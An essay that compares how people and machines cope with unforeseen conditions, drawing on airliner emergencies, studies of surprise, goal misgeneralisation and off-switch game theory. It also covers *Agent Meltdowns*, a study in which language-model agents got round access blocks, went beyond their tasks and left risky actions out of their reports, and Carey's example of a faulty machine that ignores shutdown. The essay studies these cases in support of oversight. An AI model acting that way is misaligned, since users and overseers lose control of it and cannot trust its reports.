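On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. There were 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that the debris damaged about 650 wires and the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and braking systems.

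The aircraft's designers had planned for a burst engine, because certification rules require it, but the damage exceeded what the standard model predicted. The A380 has a monitoring system that displays faults in order of priority, each with the steps for handling it. After the burst it displayed over 50, according to a count repeated in Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response*. Each alert had its own procedure, but nobody had written one for an aircraft with all of these faults at once.

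The crew first gave themselves time to deal with the problem. The captain had the autopilot hold the altitude and heading. Since the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, the pilots decided to circle within 30 nautical miles of the airport while they worked through the alerts, which took about 50 minutes.

The pilots didn't treat every alert alike. One of the first concerned a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the right wing, although the damage was on the left. They suspected that the monitoring system itself was faulty, so they compared the readings on its engine and hydraulic pages. After some discussion they decided it was probably working and followed the procedure. Airbus later confirmed that every alert had reflected a real condition. But the pilots decided against following the procedure for the fuel system. One pilot had walked through the cabin and seen fuel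 streaming from the left wing, and the crew refused to transfer any more fuel because they didn't know whether the system was intact.

Before landing, they had to find out whether the runway was long enough. They entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight into a program on a laptop, and it returned no result. The program multiplies the landing distance by a factor for each failure and adds a safety margin. At or below the maximum weight, it applied the margin to each of the nine factors. Above that weight, it applied the margin only once. If the margin were 10%, for example, the two calculations would multiply the distance by

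$$1.1^9 \approx 2.36 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.1$$

respectively. The pilots tried again with the aircraft's actual weight, which was 41 tonnes above the maximum, and the program calculated that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. An oddity in the program had made a heavier aircraft appear to need less runway than a lighter one. They landed and stopped about 150 metres from the end. Airbus later calculated that with full braking throughout they would have needed only 2,300 of the runway's 4,000 metres.

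On the ground, fuel was leaking near brakes heated to 900 °C, and the crew couldn't shut down one engine. The emergency slides were the fastest way out, but they often injure people, and the running engine was a danger to anyone outside. The crew waited until firefighters had covered the fuel with foam, then sent the passengers down one set of stairs, with cabin crew at the other doors ready to release the slides if a fire started. Nobody was hurt. This decision is an example of the fourth step of coping, judging what is acceptable, because both ways out were available and the crew had to weigh the dangers of each.

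Right after the burst, cabin crew who had seen the damaged wing made an emergency call to the cockpit. The pilots mistook the horn for another system alert and cancelled it, so they learned late what the crew had seen.

The crew had more help than usual. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including a check captain in training and the captain supervising him. The ATSB thinks the captain and first officer would probably have managed without the extra pilots, though perhaps more slowly. The autopilot also worked for most of the flight, and in later simulator tests, the aircraft was only slightly harder to control than normal.

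The investigators credit teamwork and standard procedures for the safe outcome, so this flight is weak evidence that people can invent solutions from nothing. It is better evidence for the argument by Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, that operators generally need a good deal of interpretation and judgement to follow procedures in the real world. The Qantas pilots used nearly all of the prepared steps, but they also decided when to doubt an instruction, and checked before they did.

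### Air France 447: failing at a known problem

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The table shows what happened next.

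| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose sharply. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left is correct again. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
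| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the Atlantic. Nobody survives. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This pilot mostly kept it raised. BEA found that lowering the nose when the stall warning began would still have brought the aircraft back within its limits. If he had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly as they were when the autopilot disconnected, the flight would probably have continued normally.

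Unreliable airspeed was a foreseen condition with a written procedure, and the crew had practised it in a simulator some months earlier. But that exercise included no fault messages. Over the Atlantic a series of them appeared, and none indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. The pilots never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure. The report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, attributes the excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection".

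The aircraft made the pilots' job harder. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. A guidance display disappeared, then came back with an indication to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Investigators think he may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. Norman complained about this kind of poor communication in autopilots, but the stall warning had also sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it.

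| | United 232 | Qantas 32 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | None | One for each fault, none for the combination | Yes |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three, then four | Five | Two, then three |
| Time from first sign to landing or impact | 44 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Under 4½ minutes |
| Aircraft controllable | Barely | Yes | Yes, until it stalled |

The Air France crew had a written procedure and did worst, so novelty was evidently not the only thing that mattered, and perhaps not the main one. The Qantas pilots could spend several minutes deciding whether to trust a hydraulic alert, and the United captain could send people to look at the wings and tail, but the Air France pilots had less than a minute to understand what was happening before they stalled the aircraft. The United crew also had an unmistakable diagnosis, with three hydraulic systems at zero,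 so they could concentrate on finding a response. Still, three flights that differ in many ways can't show which difference mattered most. To find out, researchers need to vary one condition and keep the others the same.

### Technicians and an expert system

In one of the earliest relevant experiments, published in 1987, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied technicians who looked for faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons with rules taken from specialists. The program displayed what to observe or measure, and the technician typed in the results until the program produced a diagnosis. Its designers had given the technician the job of collecting data for it. The study included technicians with different levels of experience and faults of varying difficulty.

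The work often didn't go as the designers had assumed. Sometimes an instruction left out a step, a technician misread a request or entered a wrong value, the equipment was in an unusual condition, or the fault was one the program could not handle. Technicians who only carried out instructions tended to follow the program in the wrong direction, while those who formed their own idea of the fault and steered the program toward it did better.

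The study was small, and its conclusions come from close analysis of how people worked, not from a large statistical comparison. It also doesn't show that people do better without a machine. The successful technicians used the program without simply obeying it, much as the Qantas pilots used their alerts. That required an understanding of the equipment, which someone hired only to type in measurements might lack.

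### Familiar emergencies without warning

Air France 447 suggests that practising an emergency may not prepare a pilot to recognise it. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in 2013 with 18 airline pilots in a simulator. They chose a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off, all of which airlines have to cover in regular training. Each pilot faced these events both as they are presented in training, where pilots know roughly what is coming, and less predictably, as they might occur on a real flight.

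When the events came in their familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Casner and his colleagues suspect that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice at responding (the third of the four steps) but little at recognising what has happened and choosing a response (the first two).

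Annemarie Landman and colleagues found much the same in a 2017 study that tested a single event. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't, and they followed the recovery steps less closely when it surprised them. In a separate paper, Landman's group distinguishes startle, a brief reflex to something sudden such as a loud bang, from surprise, which occurs when events don't fit what a person believes is going on. Surprise can last until the person finds a new explanation, and stress makes finding one harder. On this account, startle might explain the first few seconds of the Air France 447 emergency, but surprise fits the following four minutes better.

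Both experiments used emergencies that every airline pilot has studied, so they don't directly measure improvisation. If anything, they probably overstate how well pilots would cope, because volunteers in a simulator know that something may go wrong and that nobody will die. Pilots who struggle to recognise a known emergency under these conditions are unlikely to recognise an unanticipated one more easily. However, the pilots had to react within seconds, as in the Air France case, so the results may not apply to a crew that can circle for an hour.

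### What the accident files leave out

Estimates of human skill based on accident reports can be far too low because the reports omit many recoveries. Suppose airline crews meet 1,000 unforeseen events in a decade and recover from 950. The other 50 become accident reports, and two of the recoveries are dramatic enough to become famous. Someone who reads all 52 accounts finds a success rate of 4%, when the true rate is 95%. The reader would have the same 52 accounts if crews had met only 52 such events and recovered from two, so the accounts alone can't show whether crews usually recover or usually fail.

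Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to estimate the missing part in 2019. They started from a finding, based largely on observers riding in cockpits, that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Airlines made roughly 244 million flights with large jets between 2007 and 2016, with 388 accidents, and a common estimate blames human error for up to 80% of accidents. That gives

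$$\frac{244{,}000{,}000 \times 0.2}{388 \times 0.8} \approx 157{,}000$$

flights on which a crew managed a malfunction for each accident attributed to human error. Holbrook's group argues that an industry that studies only the accidents learns from a tiny and unrepresentative part of what its pilots do. The group therefore also looks for evidence in interviews with pilots and controllers and in data from routine flights.

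This is a useful correction to the habit of quoting the 80% by itself. But it doesn't show how well people improvise, because most malfunctions are minor and have a checklist. It also doesn't show how many of those flights needed the pilots to prevent an accident. If only one malfunction in 10,000 would have led to an accident without them, they prevented about 16 accidents for each one they caused, which is still impressive but far fewer than 157,000. Nobody knows the real proportion, because finding out would require leaving malfunctions alone.

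Watching people work can reveal tasks that experiments miss. Alexander and colleagues describe research on the paper strips that air traffic controllers used to keep track of flights. One experiment found few short-term problems when controllers worked without the strips. Another researcher watched controllers at work and discovered longer-term uses that the experiment had not covered. An engineer who relied on the experiment might have replaced the strips with something that didn't support those uses.

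The same bias works against machines. In its normal mode, the A330's flight control system prevents the aircraft from stalling, whatever the pilot does with the stick. Air France 447 lost this protection when its speed readings failed, and investigators analysed the consequences at length. Investigators don't open a file when the protection works and a pilot who pulled back too far on an ordinary flight lands safely. A count that includes the recoveries people make but ignores the accidents machines prevent is as biased as the accident files.

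People can also both contribute to an accident and limit its harm. On United 232, the airline's inspectors missed a fatigue crack in the engine disk 760 flights before the accident, when the NTSB thinks it was about 12 millimetres long. The crew later saved many of the passengers. Alexander and colleagues write that humans are "as often unreasonably glorified as they are unfairly maligned", and an account of this flight could do either, depending on whether it starts with the inspection or with the crew's response.

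### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether people cope with the unforeseen better than machines do, researchers would have to put both through the same events. An independent party would need to devise the events and keep them secret from the pilots' instructors and the machine's developers. Each event could be used in only one round of testing, because the instructors and developers could prepare for it afterwards.

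A fair test would give humans and machines the same information and the same means of acting. A Qantas pilot walked into the cabin and looked at the wing, which an autopilot can't do. If the machine had no camera there, a poor result might reflect missing information more than poor judgement. The human crews should be ordinary ones on a normal shift, not test pilots who have volunteered to handle emergencies. Researchers should also test mixed teams, since people mostly work with machines.

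They would have to agree on the scoring beforehand, because United 232 could count as a crash or as 184 lives saved. The score should also cover uneventful flights, because a machine that diverts to the nearest airport at every odd reading would look very safe in a test made up only of emergencies.

A researcher would also need about 80 independent trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80% at the usual 95% confidence level. Inventing 80 realistic failures that neither group has prepared for would be hard and expensive, though running both groups through the same failures could somewhat reduce the number needed.

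Nobody appears to have published a comparison that meets all these conditions. NovPhy and ARC-AGI-3 test both people and software, but only on simple games where mistakes harm nobody. Singh and colleagues did not test people, and Waymo's crash figures don't separate unforeseen conditions from foreseen ones.

In August 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with a computer steering it by engine thrust alone. The investigators of the United 232 crash had thought no training could teach a crew to do this. But the software's engineers were designing for a condition that was by then anticipated. They knew that United 232 had lost all its hydraulics, and they had years to prepare, whereas the flight's crew had 44 minutes.

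## Who decides what to do where the instructions are silent

Suppose engineers build software that can land any damaged airliner at least as well as the best crew. It might still have to choose between a short runway beside a town and a longer one in open country, ten minutes farther away. That choice depends on how much danger to people on the ground is acceptable for the sake of the people on board, which flying skill can't determine. If the airline never imagined the situation, it won't have given the software a rule for it.

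Designers tell a machine what is acceptable through a specification, which is the set of goals, rules and limits they give it. They write it with certain conditions in mind, and outside those conditions it may no longer match what they wanted. For example, "take the shortest clear route and don't touch anyone" works for a delivery robot as long as every clear floor is meant for driving on. If a builder pours fresh concrete in one aisle and leaves it unfenced, the same instruction sends the robot across it. Better motors and a better route planner wouldn't prevent this, because the problem is in the instruction. So this reason for keeping people in charge doesn't disappear as machines get better at improvising.

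### Able to manage alone, free to choose

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, distinguishes two properties that people call "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage alone, as when the French call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, and each combination has its own problem.

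| | Free to choose | Under close control |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to manage alone** | People may not understand what it is doing | Under-reliance: its abilities go unused |
| **Not able to manage alone** | Over-trust: it acts beyond its abilities | Burden: people have to do much of the work |

NASA's early Mars rovers are an example of under-reliance. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them.

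Engineers can increase a machine's self-sufficiency by building it better, but people grant its self-directedness. Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people are held responsible for consequences, and only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. This is a fair description of current practice. When Waymo's cars drove into roadworks, California directed its demands at the company.

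A company can accept responsibility for whatever its machine does and let the machine choose without a person approving each decision, much as it would with an experienced employee. The New Horizons team did something similar when it set the probe to recover from faults by itself during the Pluto flyby. But people give a machine this freedom because it has behaved well in conditions they have seen or imagined, and it may not behave as well in others.

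### Competent at the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The program still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

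During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so nothing in the program's experience favoured the designers' goal. Going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system in new conditions still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, and so scores badly on the intended one. They argue that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because the system can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

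In a maze game, researchers trained a program to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the program collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

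Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But designers can use this remedy only if they already suspect that the coin's position matters. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a program that learned to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. It had to keep learning in those levels, which is harmless in a game but less so for a robot encountering wet concrete for the first time.

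The CoinRun program still responded somewhat to the coin, missing it less often than a program that couldn't see it would have. The programs were also small and the games simple, so the experiments can't show how often the problem occurs in current systems. But the ambiguity behind it is general, because any finite record of good behaviour fits more than one goal.

### Treating the instructions as evidence

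In CoinRun, the designers' reward was correct, but the program learned something else. Designers can also write the wrong reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She doesn't expect lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. When lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that takes her reward literally drives into it.

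The remedy they propose is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the conditions she had in mind. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote for features such as dirt and grass, $\tilde{M}$ the surroundings she was thinking of, and $w$ a candidate for the weights she would really want. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

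Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is how much of each feature the robot would meet on average if it followed Alice's reward in $\tilde{M}$. The product $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is how good that behaviour would be if $w$ were what she wanted, and $\beta$ is how skilled the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees her reward. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that $w$ does not become more probable just because every behaviour scores highly under it.

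The surroundings Alice had in mind contain no lava, so the robot encounters none there, whatever reward she writes. Two candidate rewards that differ only in their weight for lava therefore get the same fraction in the formula. Her reward provides no evidence about lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that a short route across lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −92 if it isn't, while a detour is worth 6 either way. If the robot gives harmful lava a probability of only 1%, the short route is worth $0.99 \times 8 - 0.01 \times 92 = 7$ on average, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst plausible case, which is −92 on the short route and 6 on the detour, so it takes the detour.

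In simulations, this robot avoided lava far better than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, which is the ontological deficit Marron and colleagues describe.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to what the designer wants. Somebody has to record for the robot which conditions she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer further questions, since only she can tell it whether to drive towards the gold.

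### When a machine gains by asking

A machine that asks permission risks a refusal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine built to serve a person's interests should take that risk. The machine is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but it has only probabilities for $U$. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, by disabling its off switch if necessary. This is worth $E[U]$ on average.
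2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

A perfect judge allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\max(U, 0)$ in each case. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, and the same must be true of the averages:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0).$$

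The machine therefore never loses by deferring to a perfect judge, and it gains whenever $U$ might be either positive or negative.

Suppose the delivery robot finds a box in its way and considers pushing it aside. With probability 0.7 the box is rubbish and pushing it is worth +10. With probability 0.3 somebody put it there to protect wet concrete, and pushing it is worth −15. Acting at once is worth

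$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5,$$

while deferring is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$. The difference of 4.5 is the expected damage that the person prevents.

This gain depends on the person's knowledge. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1.25, half as much as acting. The gain also depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is certain the box is rubbish has nothing to learn by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. A machine that is too unsure of what people want does little of value for them, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

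Real judges make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 15 \times e = 7 - 11.5e,$$

which beats 2.5 as long as $e$ is below about 0.39. The original paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They allow an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. At $\beta = 5$, the person wrongly stops the good push 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 5.95. This may be too kind to people in an emergency, as the Air France crew's mistakes suggest. There are also people whom no machine should obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible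 to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Asking also takes time. If the delay costs $c$, deferring is better than acting only if

$$c < 4.5 - 11.5e.$$

| How often the person errs | Highest delay cost at which asking still pays |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.5 |
| 10% | 3.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.05 |

### What the person doesn't know

In the off-switch game, the person always knows what the action is worth. In an unanticipated condition, the person may know what people want but not what is happening, while the machine has sensor readings the person hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine can then do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational.

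In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

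If the assistant always waits, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 7/4, because the old code is fairly safe and refusing it usually loses a benefit.

But the assistant's advantage comes from poor communication. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user would run the code only when it matched the computer, and always waiting would be worth $(3+5)/4 = 2$. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can safely make every decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed. Limited communication is less reliable and can even reduce how often the best policy defers. For machines in unforeseen conditions, a good report of the situation is therefore at least as important as the request for permission.

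Another objection concerns faults in the machine itself. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward, which makes it count a certain harm as a benefit. In half of all cases, the faulty machine assigns a value of +54 to an action that is worth -50 to the person. It assigns a value of 0 to shutting down, so it carries on when the person orders it to stop. This happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the machine can ever gain when it works properly.

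A programmer can instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The person can then get 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey shows that this protection also fails if a faulty machine can take a route on which nobody can press the button. Even so, the example is a strong argument against relying only on the machine's own reasons for deferring, because people most need a shutdown switch when that reasoning is wrong.

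*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the opposite risk, that a machine obeys too much. A robot that follows every order can't do better than the person giving the orders. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what a fallible person wants from their orders and acting on that estimate. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

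However, the robot's model of what the person cares about has to be correct. If it leaves out a feature that matters to the person, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order. If it includes irrelevant features, the robot tends to obey more. The model is especially likely to lack something important in conditions its designers didn't anticipate, so the result supports obedience where the specification is least reliable. Milli and colleagues also recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

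Philosophers and computer scientists have continued to test the argument's assumptions. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why a machine might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a limit that the original paper had acknowledged. If the machine can find out what people want another way, it may do better to disable the switch, get the information and then decide for itself.

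### Agents that exceed their authority

The off-switch game describes what a rational machine with suitable beliefs would do. Language-model agents are not built that way, and they often carry on when they should ask. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs and introduced ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load, without anyone attacking the agents or trying to mislead them. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something the graders rated as a medium or severe risk to security, privacy or safety. These actions included searching far beyond the task, getting round access restrictions and contacting strangers.

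The designers of these agents knew that files go missing. But people who ask an agent to summarise a file seldom specify what it may do if it can't open the file, and the agents tended to treat this silence as permission. In one run, an agent looking for a file that had never existed found that its access was blocked, stopped and recorded the block. But it was set to keep working until it reached its goal, so it then continued and got round the block.

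Users often couldn't have known about such behaviour, because the agents' final reports mentioned only about half of the medium- and high-severity actions. The reports omitted 41% even of the actions that the agents carried out successfully. Users can't correct an agent's judgement about what is acceptable if they don't know it made one.

The 64.9% figure comes only from runs that contained an error, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in everyday work. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same grading method found only one medium-severity action and no severe ones. The figure also includes false claims and unsafe advice to users, which are bad but don't exceed the agent's authority. A language model did most of the grading, and a second model agreed with it 82% of the time on whether a run contained misbehaviour. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but a different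 grader would probably still find the problem.

More reasoning did not reduce the rate. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became more common as the models became more capable, although Jha and colleagues ran too few tests to establish a general trend. They suggest that developers have optimised agents to be helpful and complete tasks without sufficiently limiting what the agents may do when something blocks them.

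Goal misgeneralisation may be part of the explanation. If nearly all the jobs in an agent's training can be completed, "finish the job" and "do what the user would want" lead to the same behaviour, much as "go right" and "get the coin" did. They lead to different behaviour when the only way to finish is one the user would have forbidden. Jha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and an agent might also know what the user would want and still carry on.

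### When waiting does the harm

Nearly all of those agents could have waited for an answer with little harm, because a missing file is rarely an emergency. For other machines, waiting for permission can do harm. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that NASA designed its Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft to work without people because signals to and from Earth took too long for urgent problems or unexpected scientific opportunities. Waymo's cars added to the congestion while they waited for replies during the San Francisco blackout.

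Deferring to even a perfect judge is useless if the reply comes too late. If pushing the box would help only in the next ten seconds and a reply takes a minute, the value of deferring is 0 and the value of acting is still 2.5.

People can keep their authority in such cases by granting limited permission in advance, as an air force does when it lets the F-16's automatic recovery system take control. To cover unforeseen conditions, the permission has to describe a kind of harm and a kind of action rather than a particular situation. For example, a delivery robot might be allowed to brake or move away to prevent an injury, but not to open locked doors or move other people's property. The robot can follow this rule without a list of everything that might cause an injury. The rule will sometimes lead to mistakes, as when the robot dodges a falling shelf and ends up in wet concrete, but a ruined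 floor is much easier to put right than an injury.

Designers who leave everything else to a person can still ask too much of that person. In a preliminary study, Jha and colleagues found that stopping agents that ran unusually long prevented harmful behaviour but made the agents much less useful. If the agents instead asked for permission at every obstacle, their users might get a hundred requests a day and start approving them unread. In the box example, if the person approves everything, deferring is worth 2.5 minus the loss from the delay, which is worse than not asking.

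## Keeping people able to take over

Users who approve requests without reading them no longer act as a check on the machine, even though they are still there to answer. Bainbridge, who pointed out that operators are left with the tasks designers can't automate, also described less visible ways that automation can weaken its human backup.

An experienced process operator can raise a plant's output with a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. The difference is mostly in judging how far to turn a control and when, and this part of a physical skill fades fastest without use. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore perform like a beginner. When the output swings, she also can't tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment. And she usually takes over because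 something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they soon forget what they learned only in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a worry in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, whereas an operator who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information.

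The third weakness is attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People in such experiments get worse at spotting signals but still spot some, so Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" is too strong. But people do miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

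### Do skills really fade?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced.

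Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed as well. The later patients were slightly younger, and age strongly affects how many adenomas there are to find, but the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding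 that AI alone caused the loss. Workload is another possible explanation. The later period had 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only this one study. A second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found none. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

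| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and no group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced group, the odds of a detection afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) lies outside that interval, though the two intervals overlap.

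The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the AI is marking growths, and this habit could carry over to the next day. If so, the loss is in attention more than in knowledge. The Norwegian study can't rule out skill loss among its less experienced doctors, because a year or more of ordinary improvement as they learned could have hidden it.

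The evidence from pilots is also mixed. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' manual skills were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge was therefore probably too pessimistic about manual skill, at least for this group, but right about the thinking that goes with it, which matters more in unforeseen conditions.

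### People who never acquire the skill

Her worry about the next generation now has experimental support from software and schools. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic reported a randomised trial in which 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they did not finish significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the test than those who had it write all the code.

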